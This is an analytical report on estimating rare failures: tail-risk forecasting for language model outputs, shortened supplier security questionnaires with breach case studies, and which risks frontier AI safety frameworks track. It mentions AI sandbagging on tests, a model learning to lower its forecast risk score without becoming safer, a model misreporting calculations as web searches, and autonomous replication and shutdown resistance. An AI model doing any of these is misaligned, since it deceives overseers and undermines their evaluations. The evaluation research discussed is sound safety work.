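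Even an accurate average score would not reveal a rare failure. A model that answers 999 of 1,000 safety questions safely and one disastrously scores 99.9%. A random sample of 100 of those questions has a 90% chance of omitting the question it failed, in which case the model would score 100%, only 0.1 percentage points too high. This doesn't count against using short benchmarks to compare general ability, but developers should not use them to rule out severe risks.

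### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

A longer benchmark can miss rare failures too. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate, where *n* is the number of prompts, not the number of severe cases. At that rate, a million similar prompts could produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to bypass their safety training. For each request, it compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

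| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and even rare errors add up over 10,000 tries. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, each request would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but false alarms may still account for some of the increase.

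Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one-thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But this method requires access to the model's internals, and deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous.

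### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened. A prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. A prompt with a *p* of 1 in 1,000 will usually look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is much more likely to cause a failure than one with a *p* of 1 in a billion.

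The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of a few standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel pattern. They convert each probability into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

If *S* is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, the Gumbel pattern implies that, among the highest scores, ln *S* falls along a straight line:

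ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

(These *a* and *b* have nothing to do with discrimination and difficulty.) The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the riskiest of *n* prompts, they set *S* to 1/*n* and read off the score. In this invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts and extends the line to 100,000:

| Prompt's rank by risk | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
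|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test prompts would be likely to produce a harmful answer on a single try, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would do so on about one try in six.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose probability of causing a failure exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure across all prompts. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 10,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

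To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would respond with one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors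 were small in absolute terms.

In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also predicted fairly well when a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although a model may behave differently on real tasks.

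### Where the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts people will later send. They did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts. The method can forecast a danger only if somebody specifies the behaviour in advance and writes prompts that might cause it.

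The forecast can be badly wrong even if the test is a fair random sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 prompts, and the result was about 60 times too low.

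They explain that a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test but present in deployment. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts contained text optimised to make a model reveal a password. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. No statistical method can fix this if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

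Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to make their failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They checked for this in one experiment and found no leaks in thousands of longer answers.

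Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating a trend. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, and create variations whose results are at least as extreme. If they keep the top 10% at each of three stages and half of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The method needs no access to a model's internals and can take as few as 200 tests. But they studied only very long or repetitive answers, and their probabilities apply to artificial prompts, not to what real users type.

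In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

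The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but it did so 35.2 times. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, and they think they can reduce those differences. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

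Verification bias is also a problem here, because misbehaviour that the graders miss counts as good behaviour. The graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may reveal less in future models.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this would not help if a new model's abilities or tools change what people ask it to do, because old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger the new failure.

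## Short security questionnaires for suppliers

Companies screen suppliers because one that holds their data or connects to their systems can expose them to attacks that their own defences won't stop. A hospital can telephone the patients it cleared, but a company has more trouble finding out whether it was right to clear a supplier, because a break-in can stay hidden for months and the supplier may never announce it.

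Companies usually check a supplier's security with a questionnaire. The supplier answers questions about things such as its passwords, backups and staff training, and the customer then decides whether to sign the contract or look more closely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) traces the practice to the late 1990s. The practice spread after 2005, when Shared Assessments developed a standard form, the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire.

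Checking a supplier's security takes time for both the buyer and the supplier. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) is a study for the British government of Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. Organisations in its survey spent an average of 264 minutes checking each potential supplier that did not have the certificate. One large organisation said filling in a customer's questionnaire could take up to four hours.

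### How the short forms were made

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a list of yes-or-no questions for cloud suppliers called the CAIQ. In 2019 the list had 295 questions, and the alliance and Whistic, a company that helps customers assess suppliers, then released a 73-question version called CAIQ-Lite. Christiansen (2019) explained in *Introducing CAIQ-Lite* that the two organizations aimed for 100 questions or fewer and kept all 16 of the CAIQ's subject areas, known as control domains.

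In an interview for the Cloud Security Alliance, *CAIQ-Lite* (2022), Whistic's chief executive, Nick Sorenson, described how the questions were selected. Whistic collected feedback from its customers and used a panel of more than 600 IT security professionals to identify the questions most relevant to assessing a supplier. Research behind Whistic's proprietary scoring algorithm also influenced the final selection. Neither Christiansen nor Sorenson mentions weighting the questions by severity or comparing them with past breaches.

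Sorenson advises using the full 295-question CAIQ with any supplier willing to complete it. He defends the 73-question short form by arguing that many companies have no time to assess their low-risk suppliers at all. For those suppliers, the short form can only help, because they would otherwise be asked nothing. It does harm if customers also send it to suppliers who would have completed the full CAIQ.

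CAIQ-Lite has since grown. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM-Lite and CAIQ-Lite v4* (2024) had 124 questions and covered 91 of the alliance's 197 controls, or security measures. The 2026 version, *CCM-Lite and CAIQ-Lite*, has 138 questions and covers 96 of 207 controls. Both versions leave out more than half of the controls. The full list of controls also grew over the same period, so the longer questionnaire does not necessarily mean that the alliance regretted its earlier cuts.

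The SIG also comes in two standard lengths. Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023) recommends SIG Lite for lower-risk suppliers, or as a first step before a detailed assessment, and SIG Core for suppliers that hold highly sensitive data or are critical to the customer's business. Customers can build their own version from a library of questions.

Published question counts for the SIG vary, partly because Shared Assessments revises it every year. *SIG Lite vs SIG Core*, an article by the compliance vendor ComplyDog, reports that Shared Assessments describes the 2023 SIG Lite as having 126 questions. ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire* attributes a count of 1,855 questions for the whole library to Shared Assessments. It also cites other counts of up to 150 for SIG Lite, and of 825 and 855 for SIG Core. On these figures, SIG Lite has between 15% and 18% as many questions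 as SIG Core.

A customer therefore has to judge a supplier's risk before choosing the form meant to help assess it. If the customer wrongly classes a supplier as low-risk, the supplier never sees the extra questions in SIG Core.

### Why keeping every domain is not enough

The 2019 short form of the CAIQ keeps all 16 domains but has far fewer questions in each, an average of between four and five, compared with about 18 in the full version.

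Suppose one domain has 18 questions about access, of which 17 concern passwords and staff accounts and one concerns who can use the key that marks the supplier's software updates as genuine. An attacker with that key could send malicious software to every customer. A short form with five questions about passwords would still cover the domain, but a supplier that leaves its key on a shared drive would pass. If the developers picked five questions at random, they would have a 28% chance of keeping the one about the key. Using relevance ratings to pick the questions could raise or lower that chance, depending on what the experts had in mind when they rated them.

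### The card-payment form that lost its script questions

Businesses that accept payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, a security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council. Many smaller merchants report their compliance by filling in a self-assessment questionnaire. One of the short ones, SAQ A, is for merchants that sell online, by post or by telephone and leave all electronic handling of card data to a payment company.

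Such a merchant can still expose its customers' cards. Its web page may contain the payment company's form alongside scripts, small programs that run in the customer's browser to provide a chat window or count visitors, for example. An attacker who alters one of these scripts may be able to use it to show the customer a fake payment form and copy the card number, which is called e-skimming.

Lauren Holloway, the PCI Security Standards Council's director of data security standards, said on the council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* that these attacks had increased significantly. The council therefore added two requirements to the standard in 2022, and later added a third to SAQ A to support one of them.

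| Requirement | What the merchant has to do |
|---|---|
| 6.4.3 | Authorise the scripts on the payment page and check that nobody has tampered with them |
| 11.6.1 | Detect unauthorised changes to the payment page |
| 12.3.1 | Carry out a risk analysis to support requirement 11.6.1 |

In January 2025 the council removed all three requirements from SAQ A. Malone (2025), in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, attributes the change to feedback that the script requirements were complex to implement. Holloway said that smaller merchants found them especially challenging. The requirements were optional until 31 March 2025, when the revised form took effect, so they were never compulsory under SAQ A. There is therefore no earlier period of compulsory use to compare attack numbers against.

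The revised form, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire A and Attestation of Compliance* (2025), dropped the script questions but kept the same section headings, so someone who compared only the headings would not notice the change. The sections for Requirements 6, 11 and 12 all remain. The sections for Requirements 6 and 11 include questions about installing critical security updates within a month and scanning for weaknesses every three months.

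The council replaced them with a condition for using the form. An online merchant must now confirm that its site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect its e-commerce systems. Many merchants wanted to know how they could establish this, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria* gives them two options:

- They can protect the page with techniques such as those in requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, either themselves or through another company.
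- They can get confirmation from their payment company that its form protects the page from script attacks, provided they install it as instructed. The payment company must itself comply with PCI DSS.

The condition applies only to merchants that embed the payment company's form in their own page, not to those that send customers to the payment company's site or email them a link. A malicious script on a page that redirects customers could still send them to a fake payment site. For these pages, SAQ A relies on its more general questions about updates, passwords and scans.

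This is better than deleting the questions, because a merchant that cannot truthfully confirm the condition is not eligible for SAQ A. The condition therefore works like a hard-stop item. The second option is also sensible, because a payment company probably understands script attacks better than a florist does. But the merchant can certify the new condition by ticking a box, whereas it has to carry out tests, such as examining settings or interviewing staff, before marking an ordinary requirement as "In Place". A merchant that doesn't know which scripts its site runs could tick the box in good faith.

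Malone stresses that the three requirements remain in the full standard. For a time, though, cuts to a short form could also affect the full assessments that assessors carry out at some merchants. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) allowed a merchant and its assessor to agree to apply only the requirements on a short form. The Council's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026) changed this advice because people might misinterpret it. Merchants should now always confirm their requirements with the organisation that accepts their results, typically their bank or a card company.

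Nobody knows whether removing the questions has led to more theft. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* estimates that more than 10,500 e-skimming infections were active in 2025 and probably compromised over 23 million transactions. Recorded Future sells information about such threats, and its estimate covers online merchants of all kinds, not just those that use SAQ A.

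### Do the answers predict breaches?

Leaving out a question matters only if its answer would have revealed something about the supplier. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which has a commercial interest. Organisations that want cyber insurance fill in the broker's questionnaire, which has hundreds of questions about their own security. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares the answers with insurance claims and reports of possible claims from November 2020 to November 2021.

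The ratio for each security practice is the probability of an incident among organisations without the practice divided by the probability among organisations with it. A ratio of 2 means organisations without the practice were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Practice | Organisations that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces security settings on the organisation's systems | 96% | 5.58 |
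| Tools that control administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

Nearly all organisations (96%) answered yes to the question most strongly linked to incidents. If that percentage applies to the organisations in the claims analysis, the 4% without the practice it asks about had about 19% of the incidents. A developer who removed questions that nearly everybody answers yes to would have removed this one. The link may be based on only a few incidents, though, because so few organisations answered no.

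Some questions were informative only in combination. Marsh McLennan examined three questions about multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Their separate ratios were 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. The two ratios below 1 mean that organisations answering yes to those questions had slightly more incidents than those answering no. But organisations with none of the three measures were 1.44 times as likely to have an incident as those with all three. A short form that keeps only one question per topic could lose this information.

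These figures do not show that any practice prevents incidents, because the analysts looked at each practice separately and an organisation that does one thing well probably does others well too. Oddly, fixing critical flaws quickly had a weaker link to incidents than fixing less serious ones quickly. This may be due to chance or to other differences between the organisations.

The analysis is least informative about severe incidents. Marsh McLennan considered only practices that it expected to affect how often incidents happen, so it left out backups, incident planning and supplier risk, which are three of its 12 main topics. However, Marsh McLennan later reported in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a significant incident. Incident planning, which had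 seemed relevant only to severity, was therefore linked to frequency as well, and it ranked fifth among the practices studied.

### What Cyber Essentials shows

Cyber Essentials is also a short screen that covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection from malicious software, and security updates. Organisations assess themselves and an outside body reviews their answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

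Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The evaluation tested the controls themselves and gives little evidence of whether organisations apply them properly. Pye Tait Consulting also note that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks.

Pye Tait Consulting report a government figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has since put the difference at 92%, using data from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. Both figures are based on the number of claims rather than the size of the losses, so a minor incident counts as much as a ruinous one.

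Certified organisations may also have been safer to begin with. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations (less than 1%) had a certificate in early 2024. The certified organisations that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed thought they would have been highly likely to adopt the controls even without the scheme.

The evidence about suppliers is weaker still. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. But when Pye Tait Consulting asked 315 organisations whether such incidents had fallen since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk, only 8% said yes, 35% had noticed no reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

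Pye Tait Consulting's survey also gives a reason to distrust self-assessment, even by honest suppliers. The 516 organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as the 606 that had. In interviews, certified organisations said the certification process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. A longer standard does not necessarily solve this. ISO 27001 is a much broader security standard than Cyber Essentials, but of 53 organisations certified only to ISO 27001, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

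No published study seems to measure how often cutting questions from supplier questionnaires leads to harm. Researchers would need to give many suppliers the long form, then follow for several years those that the short form would have cleared. Marsh McLennan's data come closest to what is needed, since the company could remove questions from its own long form and count the claims that the remaining questions no longer predicted. But the results would cover incidents at the organisations that filled in the form, not harm to their customers.

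### Would a better question have prevented these incidents?

Major incidents cannot be used to estimate a rate, but they can show whether a missing question was the problem. For this purpose, Cyber Essentials can serve as an example of a short form and the SIG as an example of a long one. The current version of Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 domains, including application management, operational resilience and supply chain risk. As with the CAIQ, a relevant domain may not include the right question, and earlier versions may have differed.

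The Ticketmaster breach of 2018 is the strongest case for asking a specific question. Attackers altered an outside supplier's chat script that Ticketmaster ran on its payment page, and stole customers' card details. Britain's data protection regulator later fined the company £1.25 million. Cyber Essentials has no area for scripts on payment pages, and the council added requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 to the full PCI standard only four years after the breach. If Ticketmaster had had to justify every script on the page, it might well have removed the chat window, which customers did not need in order to pay. The council has now removed this kind of question from SAQ A.

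The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is a less clear case. Attackers inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, a program for managing computer networks, while SolarWinds was building it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number, including US government departments. Cyber Essentials does not cover how a supplier builds its software, but a question about this would fit the SIG's application management domain. SolarWinds could have answered truthfully without knowing about the intruders, so its answer would have helped only if it revealed weak controls and the customer acted on them. The short form does cover firewalls, and some customers could have protected themselves with one that stopped Orion from connecting to the internet.

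In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The outage involved no attacker, so a form designed to prevent break-ins was not aimed at it. Cyber Essentials doesn't ask whether suppliers release updates gradually, while the SIG has domains on IT operations and operational resilience. But CrowdStrike could have truthfully answered yes to a general question about testing and still misled customers. It released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could delay them, but it sent the type of file that caused the crash to everyone at once. A useful question would have had to cover every kind of update. Customers could also have asked themselves how they would keep working if the software failed.

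In the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025, the first mistake may have been the choice of security questionnaire. Drift is a chat tool for sales teams, and many customers had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a customer database. Attackers stole the digital tokens that Drift used to connect. The tokens worked without a password or second proof of identity, so the attackers could use them to copy data from hundreds of organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

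Cyber Essentials covers user accounts, but a supplier could control its staff's accounts well and still store customers' tokens badly. The SIG has domains on access control and cloud services, where a question about tokens would fit. However, a customer that saw Drift as a simple chat tool might have classed it as low-risk and sent SIG Lite. A truthful answer about how Drift stored its tokens could have helped. Even without a questionnaire, customers could have checked their own Salesforce accounts to see how much data Drift could reach, and removed any permissions the chat tool did not need.

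## Which risks frontier AI safety frameworks track and leave out

Companies use questionnaires to screen their suppliers, and developers of the most capable AI systems use a similar kind of screen on their own models. Many publish it as a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a test gives a worrying result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

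### From a test result to a decision

A framework lists the kinds of risk that the developer tests for, called tracked categories. Each category has at least one threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. Each threshold has a response, such as adding safeguards or delaying release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, with two thresholds in each.

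| Tracked category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic training to create a known threat | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat itself |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
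| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

A model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development. Every covered model first goes through automated tests. The results go to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below levels OpenAI chose in advance, the committee can clear the model without further action. Otherwise it can ask for a deeper investigation or conclude that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

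OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how a framework handles a risk it tracks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, the first time OpenAI had placed a model at that level.

In 2025, OpenAI had defined a Critical threshold but had not yet specified safeguards for models that reached it. It said it would halt further development of any such model until those safeguards were specified, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused some training by mid-August and was holding back its largest planned training run, but it was still rewriting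 the framework.

Each tracked category works like a hard-stop item. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta (OpenAI, 2023), a rise in any one category triggers the company's commitments, even if the others stay low. A model that is useless at biology but excellent at hacking therefore still gets a closer look. This prevents a total score from hiding a severe risk, but only if the risk is on the list.

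A risk missing from a framework matters because the developer treats a pass as permission to continue. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. That conclusion is sensible for the listed risks if the tests are good. A pass doesn't show that other risks are acceptable, although Google has separate policies for risks outside the framework.

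### How OpenAI's list changed

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI wanted a compact list, which it described as the minimum set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

OpenAI also wrote that the list was almost certainly incomplete. It assigned its Preparedness team to watch for "unknown unknowns" and argue for adding new categories. The team was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board.

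In April 2025, OpenAI introduced five criteria that a risk has to meet before the company will track it:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause the severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
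- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has begun.

OpenAI then split up the old autonomy category. It made self-improvement a tracked category of its own and turned other parts into "research categories", which it studies but does not have to test before each release. These include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown). Undermining safeguards, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), and nuclear and radiological threats also became research categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

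OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The new framework divides some of the risks into tiers similar to the earlier thresholds. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach.

| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
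| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Tiers |
| Chemical and biological threats | Tracked | Tracked | Tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked | Research category | Listed, but absent from the upper tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under autonomy | Tracked | Tiers, under loss of control |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, under autonomy | Research category | Exploratory tiers, under loss of control |
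| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Listed, no tiers |
| Unknown risks | Dedicated search | Periodic review of the list | General process for identifying risks |

The last row may matter most for rare severe cases. Since 2025, OpenAI has promised to review its tracked categories periodically and when it learns something significant. But the Preparedness Framework no longer gives a team the specific job of looking for dangers that nobody has listed.

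Removing a risk category can also leave other risks tested under it without a threshold. In 2023, OpenAI tested for deception under its persuasion category. When it dropped persuasion from the framework, it moved deception by a model to the research category on undermining safeguards, which had no threshold.

### Five criteria, all of them compulsory

A risk must meet all five criteria, so failing one keeps it off the list, however severe it is. This is the reverse of a hard stop. It also differs from choosing questions by expected harm, because high severity cannot make up for a risk being hard to measure.

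OpenAI gives two reasons for no longer tracking nuclear threats. The first is that a nuclear weapon is hard to make, because it requires fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of classified expertise. The second is that the company cannot fully study the risk on its own, because so much of the information is secret. The second is a weaker reason to stop tracking the risk, because secrecy only makes it harder for OpenAI to know how likely a disaster is, while the difficulty of making a weapon makes a disaster less likely. OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models helping with such weapons, tests whether the models refuse, and plans to consult the American government.

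OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion are less clear. In 2023, it warned that a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In April 2025, it wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without saying which ones. Severity is one likely candidate, because the new definition of severe harm counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a rigged election would not qualify unless it also led to one of these. Speed is another, because influence campaigns usually work gradually. If these were the reasons, OpenAI dropped persuasion because it changed its definition of severe harm, not because it had found AI less persuasive than it had feared.

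OpenAI argues that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions across society, such as labels showing where content came from. Removing the persuasion category eliminated the threshold and the duty to test each new model against it, but OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence campaigns.

Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety experts praised the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories and greater attention to emerging threats, such as models that evade safeguards, while others were concerned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete.

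Among the risks that OpenAI still tracks, only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement requires only tighter security, so OpenAI can keep a category on its list but address only part of the danger.

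### Should a risk have to be measurable?

A good reason to require measurability is that a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. A poor test may be worse than none, because a pass could reassure people without good reason. Under the earlier formula for keeping a question, a test with a detection rate close to zero prevents almost no harm but still takes time. That time adds up, since OpenAI measures every tracked category for each covered release and now releases models more often.

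The requirement also doesn't exclude every rare risk, because developers test what a model can do rather than how often disasters happen. They can check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon even if nobody has ever used AI to make one. OpenAI explicitly accepts that a risk may need strong safeguards before it has caused any harm. Biological attacks, which are rare but severe, have stayed on the list throughout.

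Frameworks are more likely to leave out new risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". A newly discovered danger has no mature tests, because nobody has had a reason to develop them. A company might then leave the risk off its list, and so put little effort into developing the tests the risk would need to be listed.

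Research categories are meant to prevent this. OpenAI promises to develop tests for these categories and to consider tracking them, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify how capable a model must be before the company acts. For autonomous replication, the planned response is to make it a tracked category. Without a threshold, people at the company have to notice the danger and decide when it is serious enough to act on.

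Risks that depend on a model's own behavior are also hard to measure, and they can undermine the tests for other risks. A model that deliberately did badly on a biology test, which is called sandbagging, could be judged safe despite being able to help build a weapon. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, if it can't, to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

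A company could also track a risk before it has a precise test by assuming that a model has crossed the threshold unless it can rule this out. OpenAI has already done this for some models without direct evidence that they had crossed it. But nobody can rule out every imaginable danger, so a developer that applied this rule to all of them would never release anything. The rule is more practical if there is already some sign of danger, or if the safeguards impose little burden.

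Whether a risk can be measured also depends partly on how much a company is willing to invest in measuring it. Google DeepMind took a different view of manipulation from OpenAI's. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google said it had developed new manipulation tests involving human participants. Success at changing volunteers' minds does not prove that a model could affect an election, but the company can use the results to compare models.

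### On the list, but without a threshold

The 2026 document lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The list looks considerably broader than the three categories tracked in 2025.

The only risks with settled tiers are the three that OpenAI tracked in 2025: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and self-improvement. For cyberattacks, the upper two tiers are very similar to the High and Critical thresholds from 2025. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, the upper two describe only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It calls its whole approach to manipulation exploratory and provides no tiers for it.

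The short cloud-security questionnaire also kept its headings but dropped many of the questions under them. Someone who compared only OpenAI's headings would conclude that manipulation was back on the list, but the manipulation test still has no result that counts as failing.

OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before it. This view has some merit, because an influence campaign involves many messages to many people, which is hard to reproduce in a test but may leave a visible pattern in a company's records. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and OpenAI cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model running on someone else's computers.

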